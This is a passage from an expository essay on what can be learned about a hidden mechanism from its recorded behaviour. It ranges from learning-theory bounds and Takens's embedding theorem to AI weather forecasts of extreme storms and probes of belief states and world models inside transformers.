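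A passive observer can't ask either type of question. The learner in the example distinguished B from BB by pressing the same button after each, but an observer has to wait for someone else to do so. If the box's users never press B three times, the wrong two-state machine fits the record, however long the record grows. But an observer who sees the owner open the lock once learns the code. A record made by someone who knows the system may include the rare inputs that matter, which random trials would take years to find.

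### Enough data, too much work

Even if a record contains enough information to single out the right behaviour, a learner may be unable to extract it. Suppose the mechanism is one of *N* candidates, and the record contains *m* randomly chosen inputs with their outputs. A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction *ε* of inputs matches all *m* examples with probability at most (1 − *ε*)^*m*. The chance that any candidate this bad survives is therefore at most

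$$N(1-\varepsilon)^m \le N e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

which falls below *δ* once

$$m \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

If the candidates are all the mechanisms that can be described in 10,000 bits, *N* is 2^10,000. About 700,000 examples are then enough to be 99% sure that every candidate that fits them all is right at least 99% of the time. That is a modest amount of data, but the formula doesn't include the work of finding such a candidate. Searching one by one could mean checking up to 2^10,000 candidates.

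Even when the available information fully determines a capability, there is probably sometimes no fast way to learn that capability from examples. Kearns and Valiant argued for this using public-key encryption in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994). In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An attacker can produce as many examples of decryption as they like by encrypting messages and writing down each pair in reverse. The published key already determines the correct decryption of every encrypted message, so no information is missing. But a fast algorithm that could learn to decrypt from these examples would break the cipher, so no such algorithm exists if the cipher is secure.

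Kearns and Valiant showed that fairly small logical formulae and finite machines like Moore's can carry out the crucial step of decryption if the input is suitably prepared. A fast method for learning either from random examples, even one that did only slightly better than guessing, would therefore crack several well-known cryptosystems, including RSA. So if those ciphers are secure, passive observation isn't enough to learn finite machines efficiently in general, though $L^*$ can learn them using queries.

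Membership queries may not help with more complicated mechanisms either. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Michael Kharitonov, uses ciphers that stay secure even if an attacker can request the decryption of chosen messages, which amounts to making membership queries. It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can predict the behaviour of general logical formulae, or of certain combinations of finite machines, even with these queries.

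These results concern the worst case, and the hard examples come from ciphers that people designed to be unlearnable. Learning algorithms do much better on English and the weather, which nobody designed that way, than the worst case would suggest. Still, the theorems show that a behaviour isn't necessarily learnable just because the data determine it.

### The conversation table

The opposite extreme is a record so complete that nothing is left to learn. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up its replies. Its makers list every possible conversation of, say, an hour, and keep those in which the machine's side is sensible. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Like the stored notebook of sums, it only looks up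 answers, but it has one for everything a person could type within the hour.

Block used the machine to defend what he called psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. The machine answers as an intelligent person would, but all the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the table. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes psychologism and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. On either view, the table fully reproduces the capability within the hour but contains no replies for anything after that.

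In practice, nobody could build such a table. English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, since most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. In a five-minute chat, a person might type 300 letters, or about sixty words. The table would therefore need answers to about 2^300, or 10^90, sensible inputs, which is more than the around 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A table for an hour of conversation would be hundreds of orders of magnitude larger.

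Knowing a system's physical size gives an observer something like Moore's bound on the number of states. A lookup table is a finite machine with far too many states to fit inside a room, so anyone who knows that a system does fit can rule the table out. If such a system keeps up a sensible conversation on topics nobody chose in advance, it must be computing most of its answers from something much more compact than a list. Long observation can therefore reveal something about the mechanism, even though a table always remains logically possible.

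### Recovering variables that nobody measured

Natural systems have no controls to operate, and observers can usually measure only a few of their variables. In the 1970s, experimenters studying the onset of turbulence usually summarised their measurements as a power spectrum, which shows how strongly a signal varies at each frequency. Takens pointed out in *Detecting strange attractors in turbulence* (1981) that it was not clear how to recover the motion from its spectrum. He proved that a series of readings of a single quantity is often enough to reconstruct that motion.

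Suppose that the system's state *x* consists of *d* numbers and changes according to a fixed rule, and that the observer measures one quantity *h*(*x*). The observer collects the latest reading and several earlier ones, spaced a time *τ* apart, into a list:

$$v_t = \big(h(x_t),\; h(x_{t-\tau}),\; \dots,\; h(x_{t-(m-1)\tau})\big)$$

If the list contains at least 2*d* + 1 readings, then for almost any rule and almost any measured quantity, different states produce different lists, and the state and the list vary smoothly with each other. The list can therefore replace the hidden state. Each list determines the next one, and the rule that connects them reproduces the original dynamics in different coordinates.

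A point moves anticlockwise round a circle at constant speed, and an observer sees only its horizontal position, cos *θ*. If the reading is 0.5, the point could be at 60° and moving left or at −60° and moving right. A quarter-turn earlier the reading was sin *θ*, which is 0.87 in the first case and −0.87 in the second, so the two readings together identify the state. If the delay were one full turn, however, the earlier reading would always equal the later one and add no information.

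The number 2*d* + 1 comes from counting equations. Two states together have 2*d* coordinates, and each reading on which they agree gives one equation in those coordinates. With 2*d* + 1 readings there are more equations than coordinates, so usually the equations all hold only when the two states are the same.

"Almost any" means that the theorem holds for a dense set of measured quantities and rules, as *Delay embedding of periodic orbits using a fixed observation function* (2017) explains, so an arbitrarily small change is enough to escape an exception. Exceptions occur in practice, often because of symmetry. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations for a much-simplified convecting fluid, with variables *x*, *y* and *z*. When plotted, their solutions circle one of two lobes and occasionally switch to the other. ThatsMaths' *Embedding* (2021) shows that a plot of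 *x* against its earlier values has the same two lobes. But the equations don't change if *x* and *y* both switch sign, so readings of *z* alone can never show which lobe the system is on.

Takens's theorem also assumes that no noise or outside influence disturbs the system, that the readings are exact, and that the state has finitely many dimensions. The last condition excludes fluids, though mathematicians later extended part of the theorem to fluids whose motion settles into a finite-dimensional set. The lists contain the necessary information, but a learner still has to work out the rule that connects them. A simple way to predict is to find a moment in the record when the system was in nearly the same state and see what happened next. If "nearly" means within a tenth of the range of each variable, a system with *d* dimensions has about 10^*d* cases to cover. A record could cover the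 thousand cases of a system with three dimensions, but no record could cover the 10^20 cases of a system with twenty. The learner then needs a rule that applies to cases it has never seen, much as a conversational system does without Block's table to rely on.

### Valleys the record never visited

Long records don't help with regions the system never enters. Imagine a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. It comes to rest in one or the other, depending on where and how fast it starts. A standard model of this is the Duffing oscillator, one version of which is

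$$\ddot{x} = -\delta\,\dot{x} + x - x^3$$

where *δ* sets the friction and the valleys are at *x* = 1 and *x* = −1. A researcher who has only ever seen the ball settle in the right-hand valley might train a model on those recordings and hope that it also gets the left-hand valley right.

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, proved that recordings from one valley of a system's landscape don't determine how a model trained on them will behave in another. If the model is flexible enough to represent any smooth dynamics, infinitely many parameter settings reproduce the observed valley perfectly and get the other one wrong. They also trained three leading methods, 50 times each, on four trajectories from one of the Duffing system's two valleys. The models reproduced that valley well but failed on the other. More data from the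 same valley made no difference, but a modest amount from both was enough for the models to learn the whole landscape.

In these experiments, training worked against the correct model, so it can't be relied on to favour that model even if it is simpler. Göring and colleagues started with networks that already reproduced both valleys and trained them further on data from only one. The error on that valley barely changed, but the error on the other rose about twentyfold. They also found that networks with the usual small random starting weights had a single resting point, so they were biased towards one valley before training began.

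A researcher who already knows what kind of equation to look for can do much better. The method SINDy takes a list of possible terms, such as *x*, *x*² and *x*³, and searches for a small combination that fits the data. Göring and colleagues proved that if the list contains the right terms, a single trajectory from one valley is usually enough to determine the dynamics everywhere. The exceptions are trajectories that satisfy an algebraic equation in those terms. For example, if the system only ever moves around the circle *x*² + *y*² = 1, then *x*² always equals 1 − *y*², and no method can determine from the data which of them belongs in the equations. A wrong list is a more serious problem, and SINDy didn't recover the second valley of the Duffing system when the list lacked the cubic term. Göring and colleagues doubt that such simple lists contain the right terms for the climate or the brain.

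Weaker assumptions can also help. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) studied systems whose behaviour changes completely when an external condition, such as the heating of a fluid, goes beyond its observed range. They trained models on many versions of a system at once, so that the models learned an internal variable corresponding to the condition. In real systems such a condition usually enters the equations in only one or two places, but in an unconstrained model it can affect everything. The spurious effects are harmless within the training range but grow steadily outside it. When they penalised unnecessary effects and let the model adjust the position of a resting point separately from the behaviour around it, the models could predict regimes that lay beyond tipping points and were absent from their data.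 The assumption about structure played the same role here as the limit on states did for Moore's boxes.

### Storms missing from the weather record

AI weather models learn from recorded behaviour on a large scale. Many train on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that combines observations with a physical model of the atmosphere. FourCastNet, for example, takes 20 variables across the globe and predicts their values six hours later, without being given the equations of motion. It forecasts several days ahead by using each prediction as the input for the next.

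In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI weather model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained FourCastNet from scratch five times on each of five versions of the record from 1979 to 2015. They then tested the 25 models on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In all the test storms, it fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa).

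| What the researchers removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong tropical storms | Equally good |
| All times with a tropical storm of Category 3 or above | Intensification stalled near 980 hPa, or the storm weakened |
| The same, but only for storms in the western Pacific | In that ocean, the storms intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
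| The same, but only for storms in the North Atlantic | In that ocean, the storms intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

Removing the strong storms took out a quarter of the data, but the second row of the table rules out the smaller dataset as the cause of the failure. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all 255 forecasts from models trained on the full record had the storm's pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the models trained without any strong tropical storms had Lee weakening at first, and none had its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days. Anyone using one of those models would have seen a forecast of a moderate storm, with no sign that anything was wrong. The same models were as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms, so the usual average scores would not have revealed the problem.

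Models trained without strong storms from the western Pacific could still forecast them there, apparently because their training data included similar storms from elsewhere. They weren't quite as good as the fully trained models, though they matched them on 3 of the 13 Pacific storms. The new location was only a modest distribution shift, because the same physical process was at work. Models trained without any strong tropical storms did have plenty of equally deep low-pressure systems from outside the tropics in their data, but these didn't make up for the missing storms. Those systems draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies the idea to Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024, which AI models could predict by drawing on similar events in other regions.

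FourCastNet's successes did not depend on reproducing all the physics in the record. Above the surface layer, a tropical cyclone's winds satisfy a balance of forces to a good approximation:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, expressed through the height *Z* of a surface of equal pressure at distance *r* from the centre. The right side contains the centrifugal effect of the wind speed *V* and the effect of the Earth's rotation, *f*. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. The forecast storms did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the centre, and the error was about as large for the models trained on all the data as for those trained without strong storms. Checking only the fully trained model's pressure forecasts would not have revealed this failure.

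### A hurricane model that works

Sun and colleagues expected other AI weather models to have the same weakness, since they learn in much the same way. A year later, an AI model called WeatherNext Cyclones was one of the best hurricane forecasting systems in the world. Google DeepMind developed it with partners including the US National Hurricane Center. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position are off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based global system, a gain of more than 30 hours of warning. The model also predicts wind strength better than a specialised American model with a much finer grid. For rapid intensification, one of the hardest things to forecast, correct predictions made up 50% of the total of correct predictions, misses and false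 alarms, up from just under 30% for earlier models.

The model has also done well in live use. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that through 6 September of the 2026 season, DeepMind's track forecasts beat the National Hurricane Center's official ones by as much as 30% at five days. Its wind strength forecasts were about as good as the official ones. According to Google's *Ask a Scientist*, the model's predictions helped the center warn in 2025 that Hurricane Melissa would grow from Category 1 to Category 5 before reaching Jamaica.

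Alet and colleagues show that machine learning can forecast some very strong storms, and write that their results challenge the view that it performs poorly on extreme events. But these results don't contradict the experiment with FourCastNet, because the new model trained on a record that included strong storms. The team also supplemented about 20 terabytes of global weather data with an archive of only about 10 megabytes, in which experts have recorded the position, wind speed and size of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. Training on both also improved the forecasts of storm tracks, by about six hours at long range.

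The archive supplies the peak winds that are missing from the global data. Those data describe the atmosphere in squares about 28 km across, which blur a storm's strongest winds, so a model that reproduces them perfectly will still predict winds that are too weak. The new model also starts from these coarse data, at two moments six hours apart, but it learned from the archive which peak winds go with which large-scale pattern. Alet and colleagues conclude that coarse data contain more information about storm strength than forecasters had recognised. This is similar in spirit to Takens's result, in that measured quantities can contain information about others that nobody measured directly.

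Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, a DeepMind model that uses the same general method but was trained only on gridded weather data. It forecast tracks better than the leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared from 2025, but it underestimated peak winds. It did learn a realistic relationship between a storm's wind and its pressure, although its training scored each variable separately. The European weather centre's AI model underestimated winds more severely, and Lowry describes its 2025 intensity forecasts as worse than using historical averages. A correction applied afterwards cut the error to a third in tests on that season. Forecasts inherit the biases of reconstructed weather data, and DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* addresses this general problem by adding satellite images and readings from weather stations.

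None of this shows how these models would handle a storm stronger than any on record. Physics-based models have an advantage with such storms because their equations apply at any strength. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* found that they predicted record-breaking weather better than AI models did. Even for ordinary hurricanes, using both kinds of model improves forecasts. The National Hurricane Center routinely averages several models to predict wind strength. WeatherNext Cyclones is more accurate than that average at short range but less accurate at long range. When Alet and colleagues combined the two, the error was about 6% lower than with the center's average alone.

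## How prediction can recover what the record leaves out

WeatherNext Cyclones can estimate peak winds from coarse weather data because its training also included an archive that listed those winds. A language model rarely has such a record to learn from. Its training text leaves out the positions of the pieces in a chess game that someone is describing, and the forgotten carry that caused a wrong sum. But these facts affect the text that follows, so a model trained only to predict the next token can reduce its errors by inferring them.

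### What the loss rewards

Next-token training scores a model by its cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability *q*(*x* | *h*) to the token *x* that actually followed the text *h*, its loss on that token is −log₂ *q*(*x* | *h*) bits. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits. Averaged over everything that might follow *h*, the loss is

$$-\sum_x p(x \mid h)\,\log_2 q(x \mid h) \;=\; H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q)$$

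where *p* is the true probability of each token. The term *H*(*p*) measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. If a 0 follows two times in three, for example, a forecast of 2/3 costs 0.918 bits on average. A forecast of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and an overconfident forecast of 9/10 costs 1.21.

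The true probabilities often depend on a hidden state *s* of whatever is producing the text:

$$p(x \mid h) = \sum_s \Pr(s \mid h)\,\Pr(x \mid s)$$

To reach the lowest possible loss, a model must make the same predictions as someone who knows how the source works and has inferred the probability of each hidden state from the text so far. These probabilities are together called a belief state.

### A source with three states

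*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that cycles through three states, emitting a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts watching at an arbitrary moment doesn't know which state the source is in, and so assigns each state a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the first symbol is 1. The source cannot have been in the state that emits 0. The state that emits 1 always produces this symbol and the random state produces it half the time, so their probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3. The source has since moved one step, so it will next emit a random bit with probability 2/3 and a 0 with probability 1/3. The chance that the next symbol is 0 is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/3.

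If the next symbol is another 1, the source must have been in the random state, because otherwise it would have emitted 0. The symbol after "11" is therefore certain to be 0.

The same calculation works for any source of this kind. Write the belief state as a row of probabilities *η*, and let *T*^(*x*) be a table of the chances that the source, starting in one state, emits *x* and moves to another. After the observer sees *x*, the new belief state is

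$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where the denominator just makes the probabilities add up to 1.

| Symbols seen | About to emit 0 | About to emit 1 | About to emit a random bit | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
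| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

An observer knows the state after at most three symbols. From then on, only the random bits are unpredictable, and the average loss is 1/3 of a bit per symbol. A predictor that uses only the previous symbol loses 0.918 bits. One that uses only the fact that 0s and 1s are equally common loses a full bit, although it could produce sequences with the right proportions of 0s and 1s.

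The chance that the next symbol is 0 is the same before any symbols appear, after "10", and after "01", but the chances for the symbol after that differ in all three cases. A predictor that kept only its forecast of the next symbol would lose information it needs one step later. Prediction also involves more states than production here, since the source has three states while the observer can pass through seven belief states: the five in the table and those after "0" and "00".

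### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky made a broader version of this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). GPTs are the language models behind ChatGPT. He was answering people who thought a model trained to imitate human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Someone can write the line "8051, 83, 97" by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right gets 8051 first and has to factor it to predict the primes. Any two primes of about the right size would make the list look right, but predicting the wrong ones would incur a heavy loss. Yudkowsky did not expect GPTs to manage this for large primes. He argued that the training task keeps rewarding ability well beyond what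 the writer needed.

Predicting ordinary text can require abilities that writing it did not. Researchers learn their results by running an experiment, but a model predicting the results section of their paper has to anticipate how the experiment came out. Similarly, someone who forgets to carry can write 37 + 45 = 72 without any special skill. To predict that mistake, a model needs to know the right answer and to have noticed from the earlier text that this writer forgets carries.

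Yudkowsky went on to call it "naked mathematical truth" that a GPT's training task is harder than being an actual human. A commenter on the essay objected that the difficulty of two tasks can be compared only at a stated level of performance. Brains also predict, the commenter argued, and predicting every signal from the retina perfectly would be as hard as predicting the Internet perfectly. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to deny that imitating human text limits a model to human ability, not to compare perfect performance at the two tasks.

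That narrower claim is right, but it concerns what training rewards, and a model may not learn all of that. Another commenter saw no reason to think that networks of a realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, would ever predict so well. For some tasks they almost certainly can't, because Kearns and Valiant's results on ciphers apply to next-token predictors too. How much of the hidden structure a model recovers is an empirical question.

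### Belief states inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues looked for belief states inside small transformers. They trained one on Mess3, a source with three hidden states that emits the letters A, B and C. A belief about three states is three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle. For Mess3, the points for the beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales and would be hard to produce by accident.

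At each position in the text, the transformer's final layer holds 64 numbers, called activations. The researchers used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these numbers that came closest to the ideal observer's probabilities. When they plotted the results, the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the texts and applied it to the other 80%. As a control, they shuffled the observer's probabilities among the texts so that each text had the wrong ones. The regression then put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce a fractal from just any data.

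A source called RRXOR was a harder test. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 0 if the first two were the same and 1 if they differed. An ideal observer of this source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. The distances between the transformer's internal representations closely followed the distances between belief states (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and only loosely followed the differences between next-bit forecasts (*R*² = 0.31), which suggests that the transformer represented more than the next-bit forecast. The representation of belief states was spread over several layers and was absent from the final layer, which only has to produce the next bit.

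These sources had at most five hidden states and three symbols. An exact belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than a transformer can hold, so any representation of it would have to be compressed. Shai and colleagues also showed that the beliefs were present but did not test how the network updated them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes an approximate way for a transformer's attention mechanism, which combines information from earlier positions in the text, to update them.

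More recent work has extended the result to full-sized language models. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites other researchers who found this year that open language models can rebuild this kind of belief geometry from the text in a prompt, and that the geometry affects the models' output.

Li and colleagues asked what happens to a belief when further training no longer rewards using it. They pretrained small transformers on sources with two hidden variables, then taught them to choose actions whose reward depended on only one of the variables. In one version, the models learned from a demonstrator who ignored the other variable. After this training, the part of the ignored variable that helps to predict the next token was 98% as easy to read from the activations as before, but the variable's influence on the models' choices had fallen to 15% of its earlier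 level. A researcher who finds a hidden state inside a network therefore has to change it, or the text it came from, to learn whether the network's decisions depend on it.

### Board positions from lists of moves

The board game Othello provided an early test in which the text described something closer to a real world. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs it encloses in a line. The legal moves depend on the colour of every disc, and so on the whole game so far.

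For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a transformer on Othello games written only as lists of squares, such as "D3, C5", without giving it the board or the rules. They trained one version on championship games and another on synthetic games made of random legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) counts 132,588 championship games and 23,796,010 synthetic ones.

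The transformer learned to predict legal moves. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate model, to read the contents of each square from the transformer's activations, and it did so accurately. When they edited the activations so that the probe would report a different position, the transformer's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. The edits are better evidence than the probe alone because they show that the transformer used the information. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a simple linear probe was enough if it labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

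### Good directions from a bad map

A model can represent its current position and still have an incoherent picture of the world around it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed this with routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north, east". They trained one model on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly altered the street lengths to mimic the effect of traffic, and a third on random walks.

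All three did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes gave the shortest possible directions for 97% of journeys that were not in the training data.

Vafa and colleagues then tested for coherence. Two cars that have reached the same intersection by different streets and are going to the same place have the same legal ways to continue, so a model with a proper map should accept the same continuations for both. A compression score measures how well the model does this, with 1 as a perfect score. The researchers also added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, so that it had to find another route.

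| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% | Detours at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions, they needed streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that crossed other streets, even for the model trained on random wandering. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to directions from a correct map. The map drawn from those directions looked much more like Manhattan.

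The model trained on wandering was larger than the one trained on shortest routes and had about forty times as much data, so the variety of its routes may not fully explain its robustness. But variety seems to matter more than quantity, because the model trained on altered street lengths did slightly worse than the shortest-route model despite having fourteen times as much data and being as large as the wandering model.

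The Othello models showed the same contrast. The one trained on championship games failed to recognise that most pairs of openings leading to the same position did so, and failed as soon as the researchers substituted other legal moves. The one trained on random games passed both tests. Experts avoid most legal positions, so their games reveal less about the rules than random games do.

Vafa and colleagues found similar incoherence in the large language models of the time, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating, but its compression score was only 0.21. Given two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be true. This is evidence that a model can be accurate without being coherent, but it doesn't measure what language models can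 do now, since much stronger models have replaced GPT-4.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and decades later Isaac Newton explained them by a force that also governs many other things. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that predicts orbits also learns the force behind them. The researchers trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). It predicted planets' positions in new systems with an *R*² above 0.9999.

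The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. The model predicted the forces poorly, although a model that already used Newton's law to predict positions should learn this easily. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. For one sample the formula was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not involve distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

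Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found much of the reason in *From Kepler to Newton*. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, with nothing to indicate that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. The transformer learned only an imprecise map of space from these tokens, and it could not calculate gravity without accurate distances. Liu and colleagues gave their own model the coordinates as ordinary numbers and tested it on a simpler problem, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun. They then varied how many past positions the model received as input and measured how well a linear probe could read different quantities from its activations.

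| Past positions the model can see | Force (*R*²) | Shape and orientation of the ellipse (*R*²) | Errors in long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Larger |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | Smaller |

With a long memory, the model apparently fits an ellipse to the positions and continues along it. With only two positions, it can't do this accurately, but two are enough to use Newton's law. If **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun and Δ*t* is a short time between readings, then

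$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{i-1} - GM\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_i}{|\mathbf{r}_i|^3}$$

where *GM* is the strength of the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. A model that sees only two positions can't predict well unless it computes something equivalent to that pull.

Even in the earlier failure, the model with a long memory recovered the shape of each orbit, which the record leaves out and nobody had told it. Physicists care most about a different quantity, but the shape was the better choice for predicting planets, because an ellipse fitted to a hundred points is less sensitive to small errors. Newton's law is valuable because it also applies to problems the training never included, such as a planet passing a second star. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model that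 has learned the law could cope with such cases.

### Why near-perfect prediction allows shortcuts

In their study of street maps, Vafa and colleagues proved that a model that always identifies exactly which tokens are legal next has recovered the complete set of legal sequences, so its map cannot be incoherent. But a model that is almost always right may have recovered very little.

They demonstrate this with a version of Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. Suppose the columns are 1,000 discs high. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns fill up only near the end of the game.

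The cross-entropy loss shows how little such ignorance costs. Compared with a perfect predictor, a model's average extra loss is

$$\sum_h \Pr(h)\; D\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

The average loss weights each error by how often its context *h* occurs in the training data. If a distinction matters for one token in 10,000, and ignoring it adds one bit of loss each time, the average loss rises by only 0.0001 bits. Training therefore puts very little pressure on a model to learn that distinction, even if the user will need it later.

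The Othello models are an example of such a shortcut. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues took models that could already predict moves and trained them to draw the board as well. The models often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. They had apparently learned little more about the position than they needed to choose a legal move. This doesn't contradict the earlier probes, since a model can contain information about the whole board and still not rely on it when learning something new.

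More varied training data increases the loss for a model that relies on superficial patterns. Random routes include intersections that shortest routes avoid, so mistakes at those intersections contribute more to the loss.

Training can also include tasks on which a shortcut fails. Liu and colleagues' first models relied on every past position being exact. When the models had to build on their own predictions, small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers fixed this by adding random errors to the past positions during training, so that the models had to learn to correct them. RRXOR already includes such a task, because a model can't predict the third bit without retaining information from the first two.

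Limiting what a model can store or look up sometimes helps too, as the orbit model with two positions shows. In another 2025 experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on sequences of left and right steps along a line with five positions. All five predicted only legal steps. The researchers then taught the networks arbitrary labels for the positions and measured how consistently each gave the same label to different sequences that ended in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48, the lowest of the five, and an LSTM scored 0.78. A transformer has access to the whole sequence, but an LSTM processes one step at a time and must compress the earlier steps into a fixed set of numbers, which it can do efficiently by keeping track of the position.

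Such limits can make predictions worse. The orbit model with the short memory made worse long-range predictions, and Shai and colleagues expect that a model can't reach the lowest possible loss if it has fewer internal dimensions than the source's simplest description has states. Someone who chooses a limit well also usually knows something about the mechanism already. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two.

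### The charge of mere mimicry

People often dismiss what language models do as mimicry. The best-known version of this criticism is in a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which says that language models "haphazardly stitch together" text "without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper is about other problems, including the environmental impact of training, biases in the data, and the risk that fluent text will mislead readers into thinking that someone meant it.

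The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), considers "stochastic parrots" a reasonable description of the models that existed around 2019 and objects to its continued use. He describes a pattern of argument in which critics accept that a system performs well but deny that its performance is evidence of intelligence, because of what kind of system it is. He finds the same pattern in the reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman whose poetry Boston printers refused to publish in 1772 because they didn't believe she could have written it. Eighteen prominent citizens examined her and confirmed that she had. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, without naming anything that would have changed his mind. (Gilestro says that he is comparing only the structure of the arguments, and not the wrongs involved.)

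He objects that such positions are unfalsifiable. He asks critics to say what evidence would persuade them, and sets three conditions. The test must be feasible, it must count equally in favour of a human or an animal that passed it, and the critic must commit to it before seeing the result. If "real" understanding makes no difference to a system's behaviour or to anything researchers can find inside it, then no observation can show whether the system has it, which makes it unidentifiable in the sense used for sealed boxes and brains.

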